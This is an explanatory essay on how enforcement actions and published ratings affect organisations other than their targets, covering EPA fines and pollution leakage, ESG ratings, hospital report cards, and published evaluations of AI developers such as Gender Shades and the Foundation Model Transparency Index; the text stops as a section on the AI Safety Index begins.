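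In 2026 Asianet Newsable reported that American firms cut their emissions by about 7% when regulators scrutinised another firm in the same county. The figure, which is for greenhouse gases, comes from *Local regulatory anticipation and GHG emissions*, a paper in the Strategic Management Journal. The paper's abstract is more cautious than the news report, describing the lower emissions as "associated with" scrutiny of a neighbour. The paper measures the response to closer scrutiny, a weaker signal than a penalty, after the EPA changed its policy on high-priority violations. Firms that already faced a higher risk of sanctions account for most of the 7%, and the pattern weakens with distance.

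If spillovers are local, their effect depends on where regulators act. Both the paper and the news report warn about "regulatory deserts", places with so little enforcement that nobody learns from it. Washington State University's *EPA criminal sanctions align with area's wealth, not pollution* (2026) describes research on the EPA's criminal prosecutions in every US county from 2011 to 2020. The prosecutions tended to be in wealthier places rather than the most polluted ones. Criminal cases are only a small part of enforcement, but if other penalties follow the same pattern, much of the deterrence happens where there is less pollution to prevent.

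These estimates compare firms close to the enforcement action, in location or line of business, with firms further away. They will be too large if the more distant firms took business from the punished firm or its cautious neighbours and polluted more.

### How a fine can help rivals

Evans and colleagues built a model to show when this will happen. Each plant in the model chooses how much to produce, which we can call q, and how much to emit, e. Producing cleanly is expensive, so production costs q²/e. Emitting is also expensive, because each unit of emissions brings an expected regulatory cost of γ. The plant's total cost is therefore

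q²/e + γe.

The cheapest choice is e = q/√γ, which makes the total cost of each unit of output 2√γ. When a regulator increases the pressure on a plant, γ rises, so the plant emits less per unit but each unit costs more to make.

The plants sell the same product at a price equal to 1 minus total output, so the price falls as the industry produces more. Each plant picks the output that earns it the most profit, given what the others produce. If one plant's costs rise, it produces less, which raises the price a little and leads its rivals to produce more.

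Suppose ten plants each have a γ of 0.05, produce 0.0503 units and emit 0.2247. A regulator then raises γ to 0.06 for one plant, and the other nine learn nothing from it. That plant's cost per unit rises from 0.447 to 0.490. The price is only about 0.50, so the plant loses most of its profit margin and cuts output by 77%. Its emissions fall to 0.0467.

Each rival increases its output by about 8%, and its emissions rise from 0.2247 to 0.2421. The increase is small for each plant, but there are nine of them:

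- The punished plant emits 0.2247 − 0.0467 = 0.1780 less.
- The nine rivals together emit 9 × (0.2421 − 0.2247) ≈ 0.156 more.

Emissions at the punished plant fall by 79%, but rivals offset about 88% of the cut, and the industry's total emissions fall by only 1%. Measuring only the punished plant would therefore overstate the effect on the industry.

The punished plant's output collapses in this example because margins are thin, but the share that rivals replace doesn't depend on thin margins. With N plants, rivals replace (N − 1)/N of the lost output, which is nine-tenths for ten plants and half for two. The offset in emissions is slightly smaller because the punished plant also becomes cleaner per unit. In markets where one firm's cutback encourages others to cut back, rivals' emissions would fall rather than rise, but Evans and colleagues argue that manufacturers in the same industry mostly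 compete for the same sales.

The result also holds only if the penalty raises the cost of future pollution. A fine for an incident years ago would not change output in this model if managers expected no further penalties.

To add reputation to the model, suppose the regulator that imposed the penalty oversees five of the ten plants, and the four unpunished plants in that group face 60% of the extra pressure. The other five have a different regulator and face none. The table compares this case with the first one, and with a case in which one regulator oversees all ten plants and all face the full pressure. The percentages are changes in emissions, calculated from the model's equations.

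| Who feels the extra pressure | Punished plant | Others under the same regulator | Plants under another regulator | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the punished plant | −79% | +8% | +8% | −1% |
| Half the industry | −62% | −29% | +27% | −5% |
| The whole industry | −16% | −16% | (none) | −16% |

A regulator's strong reputation makes enforcement leakage worse among plants outside its jurisdiction. Plants under the other regulator emit 8% more when only one plant cuts back and 27% more when five do, because there is more business to take over. The whole industry improves most in the last case, even though the punished plant improves least, because no plant gains an advantage over the others.

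### Does it happen in practice?

Evans and colleagues tested the model on large plants that make pulp, paper, chemicals, steel or petroleum products in the eastern half of the US and the industrial Gulf states. They had monthly reports of suspended solids from 415 plants between 1998 and 2006. State agencies do most of the enforcement under the Clean Water Act, so plants in neighbouring states may compete for the same customers but answer to different regulators. The median fine was $11,500.

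After a fine, other plants in the same state and industry reduced their discharges by 9% to 13% over the next year, depending on the statistical controls. Plants in the same state but other industries reduced theirs by 2% to 4%. Plants in the same industry within 600 miles, but in a different state, increased theirs by 3% to 4%.

The increase is smaller per plant than the reduction among rivals in the same state, but it affects more plants. Evans and colleagues multiplied each estimate by the average number of plants in that group. The changes in this table are in percentage points of a plant's permitted discharge and come from their preferred version of the analysis.

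| Plants that the regulator did not fine | Average number | Change per plant | All plants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same state, same industry | 10 | −2.64 | −26.4 |
| Same state, different industry | 22 | −0.76 | −16.7 |
| Nearby state, same industry | 35 | +0.84 | +29.5 |

The increase of 29.5 offsets 68% of the combined reduction of 43.1; Evans and colleagues round this share to 70%. The calculation treats all plants as equally large and leaves out any reduction at the fined plant itself.

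The 68% offset is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in nearby states runs from about 0.03 to 1.66 points, which implies an offset between 2% and 135% if the other two estimates are exactly right. Evans and colleagues also used a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase and so makes a positive result easier to get. Even then, the increase was significant at the usual 5% level in only one of their four main versions of the analysis.

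Other checks make it more plausible that the increase is real. It was larger among plants closer to the fined one, and there was no effect beyond 700 miles, which makes sense for heavy goods that are expensive to ship. The estimate became larger and more precise when the researchers allowed for yearly changes specific to each industry and region, such as a surge in local demand for steel. The increase was also bigger at firms that owned only one plant, which suggests it wasn't just companies moving production from the strict state to their own plants elsewhere.

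Evans and colleagues had no monthly figures for how much each plant produced, so they could not confirm that rivals polluted more because they were selling more. One reason a fine of only $11,500 could affect plants in another state may be that it makes many plants in its own state more cautious, as in the second row of the simulation. A fine also brings legal costs, closer attention from the regulator and sometimes protests, so it can hurt a plant much more than the payment alone would.

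Plants in other industries improved much less than the fined plant's direct rivals in the same state, which contradicts the simplest version of the model. They share the fined plant's regulator but don't compete with it, so nothing should weaken their response and they should improve more than its rivals. Evans and colleagues suggest that managers pay more attention to penalties at plants like their own, which would also fit Johnson's finding that workplaces in other sectors did not respond to OSHA's press releases. In the simulation, halving the reputation effect for plants in other industries is enough to make them improve less than direct rivals.

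Most of the extra pollution in nearby states was probably legal. The average plant discharged about a quarter of what its permit allowed, so it could discharge much more without breaking its limit. Rivals did not break their limits significantly more often in the first year after a fine in another state, though violations rose somewhat in the second year. Pollution could therefore increase in a neighbouring state's rivers without its regulator having any violation to punish.

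Evans and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had systematically documented enforcement leakage before them. They cite Gray and Shadbegian's 2007 study of air pollution, in which enforcement improved compliance at neighbouring plants in the same state. Compliance at neighbouring plants across the state border got slightly worse, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. There is therefore much less evidence for leakage than for improved compliance among plants that share a regulator.

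### How long do the effects last?

Among the paper mills, the 64% reduction in violations shrank to about 27% in the second year, which could be due to chance. In the later study of several industries, the drop in pollution at plants in the fined plant's own state and industry was almost as large in the second year as in the first, but the effect on other industries had disappeared.

Dasgupta and colleagues found that plants near an enforcement action eventually increased their emissions again, unless they were close to a socially responsible fund that held their parent company's shares. Chen and colleagues followed firms for only three years after a lawsuit, which may be too short to show a similar reversal.

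Managers' beliefs may partly explain why the effect fades. Shimshack and Ward point out that if managers think the regulator might be changing, they will give more weight to recent events, so an old fine will gradually lose its influence. How plants reduce pollution probably also matters. Evans and colleagues note that plants mostly change their water pollution by adjusting what they spend on day-to-day operations, and rarely by installing equipment. A manager can therefore stop running the treatment system so carefully once the danger seems to have passed. The plants near socially responsible funds adopted more pollution-control measures and their cuts lasted, although continued pressure from the funds may also have contributed.

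The extra pollution in other states may last as long as the improvement, so fading does not necessarily solve the problem of leakage. In the preferred analysis, rivals in nearby states discharged 0.84 points more in the first year and 0.73 points more in the second. Including the second year for plants in the fined plant's industry raises the offset from 68% to about 85%. Plants in other industries within the state also discharged more in the second year. That increase could easily be chance, and the model does not predict it, but including it would push the offset above 100%. These figures are too imprecise to show that fines increase pollution overall, but the offset could be larger than 68%.

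### When rivals answer to different regulators

A regulator that looks only at its own territory will tend to overestimate how much its penalties reduce pollution. In the Clean Water Act data, a state agency would have seen pollution fall at plants throughout the state after a fine. Any increase would have appeared in another agency's records, probably as legal discharges that nobody had reason to investigate.

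The same risk exists in any industry where competitors answer to different regulators. It is greatest when most competitors are outside the punishing regulator's reach, customers can easily switch to them, and the penalty makes continued production more expensive for the punished firm. Shipping costs seem to have kept the effect within a few hundred miles for paper, steel and chemicals. If a product costs almost nothing to deliver, a rival anywhere could take the business. The damage would be worse if that rival did more harm per unit than the firm it replaced.

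A penalty that frightens every competitor avoids this problem because it gives none of them an advantage. The lawsuits studied by Chen and colleagues may have worked this way. Rivals' profits and pollution both fell even though the industry leader had been weakened, which suggests that they worried more about being sued next than about winning the leader's customers.

Evans and colleagues conclude that separate regulators may need to coordinate their enforcement. In their model, coordination would raise the expected cost of pollution for plants on both sides of the border, so those outside the punishing state would have less reason to expand. Managers of those plants would have to believe that their own regulator was also prepared to impose fines, so it could not just repeat news of the first regulator's fine.

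## Do published ratings improve organisations that were not rated?

Managers who read about a competitor's fine learn about a regulator that could also fine them. News of a competitor's bad rating is less alarming because a rating carries no penalty, so it changes conduct only if investors, customers, staff or the managers themselves care about it. A firm that the rating agency doesn't cover may also see little chance of getting a bad score.

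Most research on ratings is about the organisations that were rated. This section starts with that research because a rating that does not affect the organisations it covers is unlikely to affect others.

### How rated firms respond

KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency, rated companies for socially responsible investors. It listed each company's environmental "strengths", such as recycling, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste. In 2001 it extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest listed US companies, and in 2003 to another 2,000 smaller ones. The expansion is useful to researchers because KLD chose these companies by size, regardless of whether they polluted or wanted a rating.

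Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, predicted that firms with poor ratings would respond most, especially if they could improve cheaply or had a lot to gain. They found that firms newly given a poor rating (at least one concern and no strengths) cut their toxic emissions more than unrated firms and firms with better ratings did.

Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, studied the same expansion and also found that poorly rated firms cut their emissions more than unrated ones. Firms with neutral or good ratings cut theirs at least as much as the poorly rated firms did. The difference between the two rated groups could easily be due to chance, so coming under scrutiny may matter as much as getting a bad rating.

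Firms can often make such cuts quickly and cheaply. Sharkey and Bromley give the example of a chemicals company whose shift supervisors began walking round every four hours to look for leaks. A bad score can cost much more. Lyon and Shimshack studied Newsweek's 2009 environmental ranking of the 500 largest US firms (described in Social Science Space, 2012). After the ranking was published, shares in the top 100 did 0.6% to 1.0% better than shares in the other 400, allowing for market movements. For a company worth $20 billion, that is a difference of $120 million to $200 million.

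*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's early ratings in the 1990s, in which firms performed worse after receiving a favourable rating. According to BYU Marriott (2022), the study covered 379 firms, and charitable giving fell by 25% after high marks for philanthropy. The researchers suggest that a company may not welcome praise for something that society doesn't value in a business.

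### Being told and being exposed

A bad published rating may tell managers something they didn't know, and it also reveals their organisation's poor performance to everyone else. A study of Wisconsin hospitals separated these two effects.

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison that buys health care together, published a report on deaths and complications at 24 hospitals in south central Wisconsin. The report listed the best performers first. It was distributed with the Madison newspaper, and some employers posted it to their workers' homes. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared these hospitals with the state's 98 other general hospitals. Some of those 98, chosen at random, each received a private report on its own performance, and the rest received no report.

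Scores varied most in maternity care, where eight of the 24 named hospitals did worse than expected. Hospitals thought heavy bleeding after delivery was a major reason for low scores. After nine months, the researchers asked all three groups about their improvement work. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) followed up on the hospitals' results after two years.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
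|---|---|---|---|
| Types of maternity improvement work, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Types of cardiac improvement work, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity care working to reduce bleeding | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in maternity care still worse than expected after two years | 1 in 8 | two-thirds | almost two-thirds |

The low-scoring hospitals that received private reports knew as much about their own maternity results as the named hospitals did, but far fewer of them acted. The groups of low scorers are small (the figures on bleeding cover 34 hospitals in all), but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

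Staff at the named hospitals expected the report to affect the hospitals' public image but not their share of patients. Hibbard and colleagues indeed found no movement of patients away from low-rated hospitals. Most local doctors worked with a single hospital, so changing hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too. But people did remember the report. Before publication, 40% of those surveyed could correctly name a low-rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could do so. Hibbard and colleagues suggest that a damaged reputation could reduce donations to a hospital or strain its relations with doctors.

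The named hospitals were also the most sceptical about the report, so an organisation can act on a rating without accepting it. Their staff rated the report's validity at 2.1 out of 5, against 2.6 at hospitals with private reports, and the named hospitals with the lowest scores were the most dismissive.

The comparison is limited because the researchers did not choose the 24 named hospitals at random, and the Alliance may have been pressing those hospitals about quality for years. The results for patients are also less clear than the results for improvement work. When a second analysis adjusted for hospital size and for how much scores naturally vary, hospitals with public and private reports improved by about the same amount, and both improved more than hospitals with no report. The public group improved more than the private group only when the researchers left out one large hospital whose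 maternity rating had fallen. So there is good evidence that publication led hospitals to do more improvement work, but weaker evidence that it helped patients more than a private report would have.

### Better scores without better conduct

Some of the named hospitals expected to raise their scores without improving care. When Hibbard and colleagues asked these hospitals how their scores would improve, 15% mentioned only changes in how they coded cases.

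Ratings can also reward the wrong things. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that KLD's ratings of environmental "concerns" summarised a firm's past record fairly well, but its ratings of "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or violations. A firm could therefore gain strengths without becoming any cleaner. Even an accurate rating can draw effort away from whatever it leaves out. The Commonwealth Fund reports that Wisconsin physician groups improved in many areas, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening, after an initiative published their results. But the groups could act on only some of the measures and had to choose among them.

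The most harmful way to improve a score may be to avoid difficult cases. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 severely ill ones, of whom 10% die. On average, 2.8 of the 100 die. If the surgeon turns away ten of the severely ill patients, an average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 die, and the published death rate falls from 2.8% to 2.0%. But if 15% of the ten die without the operation, total deaths among all 100 rise from 2.8 to 3.3. Statisticians can adjust the published rate for how ill the patients were, but only if their data include whatever led the surgeon to refuse those ten.

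Something like this seems to have happened in New York and Pennsylvania. New York published hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery from December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. It covered everyone who arrived at hospital with a heart attack, as well as those who had a bypass. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little choice about who arrives with a heart attack.

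Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients already were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, that cost fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two states and barely changed elsewhere. Among all heart attack patients, it rose by a similar amount in both groups of states (8.5% and 9.4%). Hospitals in the two states were therefore performing bypasses on healthier patients, even though their heart attack patients as a whole were no healthier.

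Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients worse off overall, at least in the first few years, although bypass patients' death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by more than 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. Their death rate rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Healthier heart attack patients had more bypasses, with little benefit.

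Doctors' accounts support this explanation. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier bypass candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Better design might prevent much of the harm. Dranove and colleagues suggest rating hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, so that turning patients away from surgery doesn't improve the score. California and Wisconsin reported death rates by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence that hospitals there changed who had surgery. Heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. This is weak support, though, because the researchers doubted that the two states' reports had much influence on treatment decisions. The New York and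 Pennsylvania report cards also had a benefit worth keeping, because more of the sickest heart attack patients ended up in teaching hospitals.

American firms report their own toxic emissions, but the law requires the reports, and the Environmental Protection Agency inspects sites and can fine firms for misreporting. If rated firms were reporting lower emissions without cutting them, the apparent cuts should be smaller where inspections are common and lying is riskier. Sharkey and Bromley found no sign of this, but their test was rough. It used the inspection rate in the state where each firm had its headquarters, which may not be where its plants were, and the inspection data came from 2009, five years after the period they studied.

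### Firms without a rating

Sharkey and Bromley also asked whether firms pollute less when more of their competitors have ratings. They had several reasons to expect this even of unrated firms. Managers meet at trade associations and pick up the same ideas about what is acceptable. Ratings show them which firms to learn from. Unrated firms may also pollute less because they expect to be rated soon, much as some employers without unions have improved pay and benefits to keep unions out.

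The study followed 252 firms from 2000 to 2004, in industries such as manufacturing, mining and electricity. Sharkey and Bromley identified each firm's competitors, or peers, by comparing the product descriptions in annual filings. On average, KLD rated about 26% of a firm's peers, and the share rose as the agency expanded. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows how a firm's emissions changed when the share of its peers that were rated rose by one percentage point.

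| Type of firm | Change in emissions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor rating | −15% | Yes |
| Good, mixed or neutral rating | −9% | Yes |
| No rating, all industries | −1% | No |
| No rating, less competitive industries | −2% | No |
| No rating, more competitive industries | −1% | No |
| No rating, less regulated industries | about 0% | No |
| No rating, more regulated industries | −7% | Yes |

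Rated firms responded to their peers' ratings, but on average unrated firms did not. Unrated firms did respond in heavily regulated industries (mining, oil, paper, chemicals, metals and utilities). Those are the only industries where this evidence supports the claim in Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* that rated peers can influence companies without ratings.

Sharkey and Bromley compared each firm with itself over time, so lasting differences between firms could not produce the result. They controlled for the share of peers that were large, because large firms were more likely to have ratings and smaller firms may copy them whether or not they are rated. They also controlled for whether peers' emissions had fallen, because new technology or rules could have reduced emissions across an industry. The results hardly changed. But the researchers could control only for a steady trend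 over time, because separate controls for each year overlapped too much with KLD's expansions in 2001 and 2003. Other events in those years could therefore have affected the estimates.

The effect sizes in the table are hard to believe. In the same model, emissions fall by 47% a year apart from any effect of ratings. This may be because the researchers used the logarithm of emissions, so a firm that goes from 10,000 pounds to zero counts about 13 times as much as one that halves its emissions. A few firms that stopped releasing chemicals could therefore have a large influence on the average. Some of the finer comparisons are even less plausible. One implies that a poor rating multiplied emissions by about 2,000 at firms in competitive industries with an average share of rated peers. Only about 70 of the study's 854 yearly observations come from poorly rated firms, which is probably too few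 for such fine comparisons.

The average result for unrated firms is too imprecise to show whether they responded to the ratings or ignored them. For a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of rated peers, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in emissions of about a third to a rise of about a quarter. Five years may also be too short to detect a response, because Sharkey and Bromley suggest that unrated firms might respond in the same way as rated ones, but more slowly.

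The result for regulated industries needs similar caution. Sharkey and Bromley had not predicted it, and they describe their comparisons between industries as preliminary. They ran five tests on unrated firms, and if ratings had no effect on those firms, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be roughly one in ten. But the result is plausible, because in several of these industries other plants cut their pollution after a regulator fined a competitor. Managers of an unrated paper mill may care little about socially responsible investors but still worry that attention to their industry's pollution will bring an inspector.

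In the Wisconsin study, the published ratings seem to have done little for the unrated hospitals that received no report. Only 9% of the low scorers among them were working to reduce bleeding after nine months, and most still had poor results after two years. Some may not have known they had a problem, because they didn't have their own scores, but most of the low scorers with private reports didn't act either, even though they knew. Because the study included no hospitals outside Wisconsin, it can't rule out that both groups would have done even less if the Alliance had published nothing.

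The report may have helped the unrated hospitals later by prompting a training campaign. After the 2002 survey, a statewide coalition of maternity care providers began teaching hospitals how to prevent, recognise and treat bleeding after delivery. It aimed the campaign at every Wisconsin hospital that delivered babies, including those the Alliance had never rated. Hibbard and colleagues regard the campaign as a direct result of the public report. They did not measure whether it helped the unrated hospitals, but if it did, those hospitals improved mainly because of the training rather than fear of a bad rating.

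More recent research has found that ratings can spread the effects of a regulation to firms it doesn't cover. In 2017 Britain required some employers to publish the gap between men's and women's pay. Keeve, in *Disclosure Spillovers Through ESG Ratings*, found that firms outside the rule became more likely to publish their own figures if their environmental, social and governance ratings were close to those of firms the rule covered. Similarity in ratings mattered more than similarity in market value. Keeve attributes this to rating agencies comparing firms with their peers, which means a firm that doesn't disclose when its peers do may receive a lower rating. The finding supports Sharkey and Bromley's result for rated firms, but because all these firms had ratings, it isn't evidence that unrated firms would respond the same way.

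Sharkey and Bromley suggest that rating every firm in a field may not always be efficient, because some unrated firms respond as well. Their results support this only in heavily regulated industries, and nobody has yet confirmed that finding with other data. In other industries, the effect on unrated firms could be substantial or zero. An agency that wants a particular firm to improve has much better evidence for rating that firm than for rating its competitors.

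## What happened after AI developers' results were published by name?

Researchers have published test results for named AI products since at least 2018, so other developers have had time to react. The clearest evidence still comes from an early case, facial analysis software, because researchers later tested both companies that the first study had named and companies that it hadn't.

### Facial analysis software

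In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that classifies people in photographs as men or women. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. The test photographs were portraits of parliamentarians, about half of them darker-skinned. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with any other group. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies privately in December 2017, and the New York Times reported them in February 2018, naming the companies.

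Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original had not covered. The table shows the gap between each product's error rates for darker-skinned women and for the group with its lowest error rate.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
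| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three companies named in Gender Shades released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their updates. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, similar to the named companies' error rates before publication. Kairos knew about the study, because its chief executive had written publicly about it.

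This suggests that the spillover was weak but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% then, it would have improved slightly more than IBM did. The unnamed companies also had less time. Microsoft and Face++ took 27 weeks from the private warning to release their new versions, and the retest came less than 28 weeks after the New York Times article. Amazon and Kairos may have had updates on the way. The two companies also weren't a random sample. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded to the study.

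The named companies may also have improved more on this test than on others. They never received the photographs, but the paper gave enough detail for a company to build a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97% in the retest. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms from most of the industry on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A related problem was therefore still widespread well after Gender Shades, though this test had no earlier measurement to compare with either.

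In June 2020, after protests across the US about racial equality, Amazon stopped police from using its facial recognition for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law, and IBM left the market. These decisions concerned who could buy the technology rather than its accuracy, and the protests explain their timing better than Gender Shades, which was two years old. By then the retest had also named Amazon. But campaigners had used Gender Shades against Amazon before that, and shareholders cited the study in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police. Outsiders can therefore use an evaluation finding to put pressure on a firm it didn't name, whether or not the firm's managers would have reacted to it themselves.

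### A transparency score that rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The score is based on 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer discloses, such as how much computing power it used or what it pays the people who label its data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported a large improvement in scores over the first edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of that improvement had disappeared.

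| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Questions | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged |
| Who compiled the evidence | Researchers | Developers | Developers (7) and researchers (6) |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new way of collecting evidence. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers to fill in a report, and developers used it to disclose information they had never published before, which added an average of 14.2 points to their scores. Without those points the average would have been about 44, only 7 above the first edition. Some of those 7 points may have come from the different mix of developers, or from companies knowing where to find their own documents.

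Developers did disclose new information, however. AI21 Labs and Writer, two smaller developers, revealed the carbon emissions from training their models. All eight developers that appeared in both editions raised their scores, but unevenly, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining 1. The index clearly led companies that agreed to answer its questions to disclose more, but it is harder to tell whether it also influenced companies that did not take part.

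The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret, because the questions, the set of developers and the reporting rules all changed at once. The table removes the second problem by comparing only the nine developers that appeared in both editions, using the scores and changes given in the two papers.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
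| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |

The average score of the nine developers that stayed in the index fell from about 55 to 49, which accounts for about a third of the 17-point drop in the overall average. The rest came from the change in which developers were included. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, and the four that replaced them averaged about 22.

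Mistral and Anthropic did not write their own reports in 2025, so the researchers compiled the evidence themselves. If we also leave out these two, the average for the remaining seven developers falls only from 56 to 54. This comparison still uses two different sets of questions, and the new ones are often stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the specific abilities it had trained the model to have.

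A small change in the average score can hide large changes at individual companies, and some scores fell because companies disclosed less. Wan and colleagues give examples of developers refusing in 2025 to answer questions they had answered in 2024. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud computing provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it used. Meta still disclosed which chips it used but not how many, and it published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral's score fell partly because the researchers scored a different kind of product. In 2024 anyone could download its main model, but by 2025 its main model was one that Mistral kept on its own servers.

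Among the six developers that have appeared in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. Publishing their scores by name did not stop them from becoming more secretive, perhaps because secrecy had become more valuable. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits over training data and to the huge sums companies now invest in computing. Google told them that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods.

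IBM and Writer, the two developers that improved, sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from. IBM uses the origin of its training data to advertise its models. Its answers also follow the format of the sample answers in the researchers' template almost exactly, so IBM seems to have used the index partly as a set of instructions. Other developers could follow the same template without appearing in the index, but there is no evidence that they have.

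### Developers scored for the first time

If a published ranking improves developers that it leaves out, those developers should score fairly well when it first includes them. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues compared newly included developers with those assessed before, following the example of the Gender Shades retest. The six newcomers averaged 57.5, only about a point below the eight previously assessed developers.

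The newcomers' results probably reflect who volunteers for an evaluation more than how the 2023 scores influenced the industry. They look like strong spillover when compared with the average of 37 from when every developer was new. But these newcomers had volunteered, could read the questions in advance and wrote their own reports, and five of the 19 developers approached did not take part.

The four newcomers of 2025 averaged about 22, compared with 49 for the returning developers. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Part of the gap arises because none of the four wrote its own report. Two returning developers, Mistral and Anthropic, didn't either, and they averaged 32, only 10 points above the newcomers. But two companies are a poor comparison group, especially when one scored 46 and the other 18.

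Developers that decline to write reports may simply be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this with six questions whose answers are public whether or not a developer writes a report, such as whether it releases its model for download. Developers that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5.

As with Amazon and Kairos, there is no earlier measurement of these four developers, so we can't tell whether they had become more open since 2023. But low scores limit how large the spillover could have been. The first two editions can have added at most 14 points to xAI's score, even if it would have disclosed nothing without them. Several of those points are for things that every developer in the index publishes, such as terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Not knowing about the index is unlikely to explain xAI's low score, because the researchers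 had invited it to take part in 2024.

The limit is less informative for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which scored about as well as Meta. It is also less clear that the index measures these two companies fairly. Wan and colleagues all work in the US, and although they had a Chinese speaker run extra searches, they acknowledge that some of their questions may assume Western ways of doing things.

### Do large developers only try to avoid the bottom?

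Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. In the formula q × L from the first section, L would be large for the company in last place and close to zero for one in the middle.

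Amazon fits this account well. It came last in 2023 with 12 points, rose to 41 the next year and has stayed near there. Meta fits less well, because it dropped from first place in 2023 to a score just below DeepSeek's. xAI is not a small company either, yet it shares last place and has made little visible effort to improve. Scores also tend to drift towards the middle even when no company is trying to change its position, because a company in last place has more room to rise than to fall.

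A simpler explanation for the cluster is that these five companies publish what involves little effort or commercial risk and withhold the rest. That would put them somewhere in the middle even if they ignored the ranking. They have large policy teams, so they score fairly well on questions about rules for users and safety policies. They also have valuable secrets, so they score badly on data and computing power. One set of scores isn't enough to tell whether the companies are doing this or deliberately trying to avoid the bottom, and Wan and colleagues offer their suggestion only as a hypothesis.

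If companies are judged against one another, adding weak newcomers to a ranking could reduce the pressure on everyone else, because a score of 35 looks better once two companies have 14.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists the December 2025 edition as the latest, and no 2026 edition appears to have come out. The next edition may show an improvement that has little to do with the index, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues matched some of their questions to the official template for that summary, and they expect the law to raise scores.

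### Safety grades from 2025 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI developers on safety. It published the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* in December 2024. The table starts with the second edition, from July 2025, because it used revised questions. The third edition followed in December 2025, and the latest came out in July 2026. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, with a C worth 2.0 and a C+ about 2.3.

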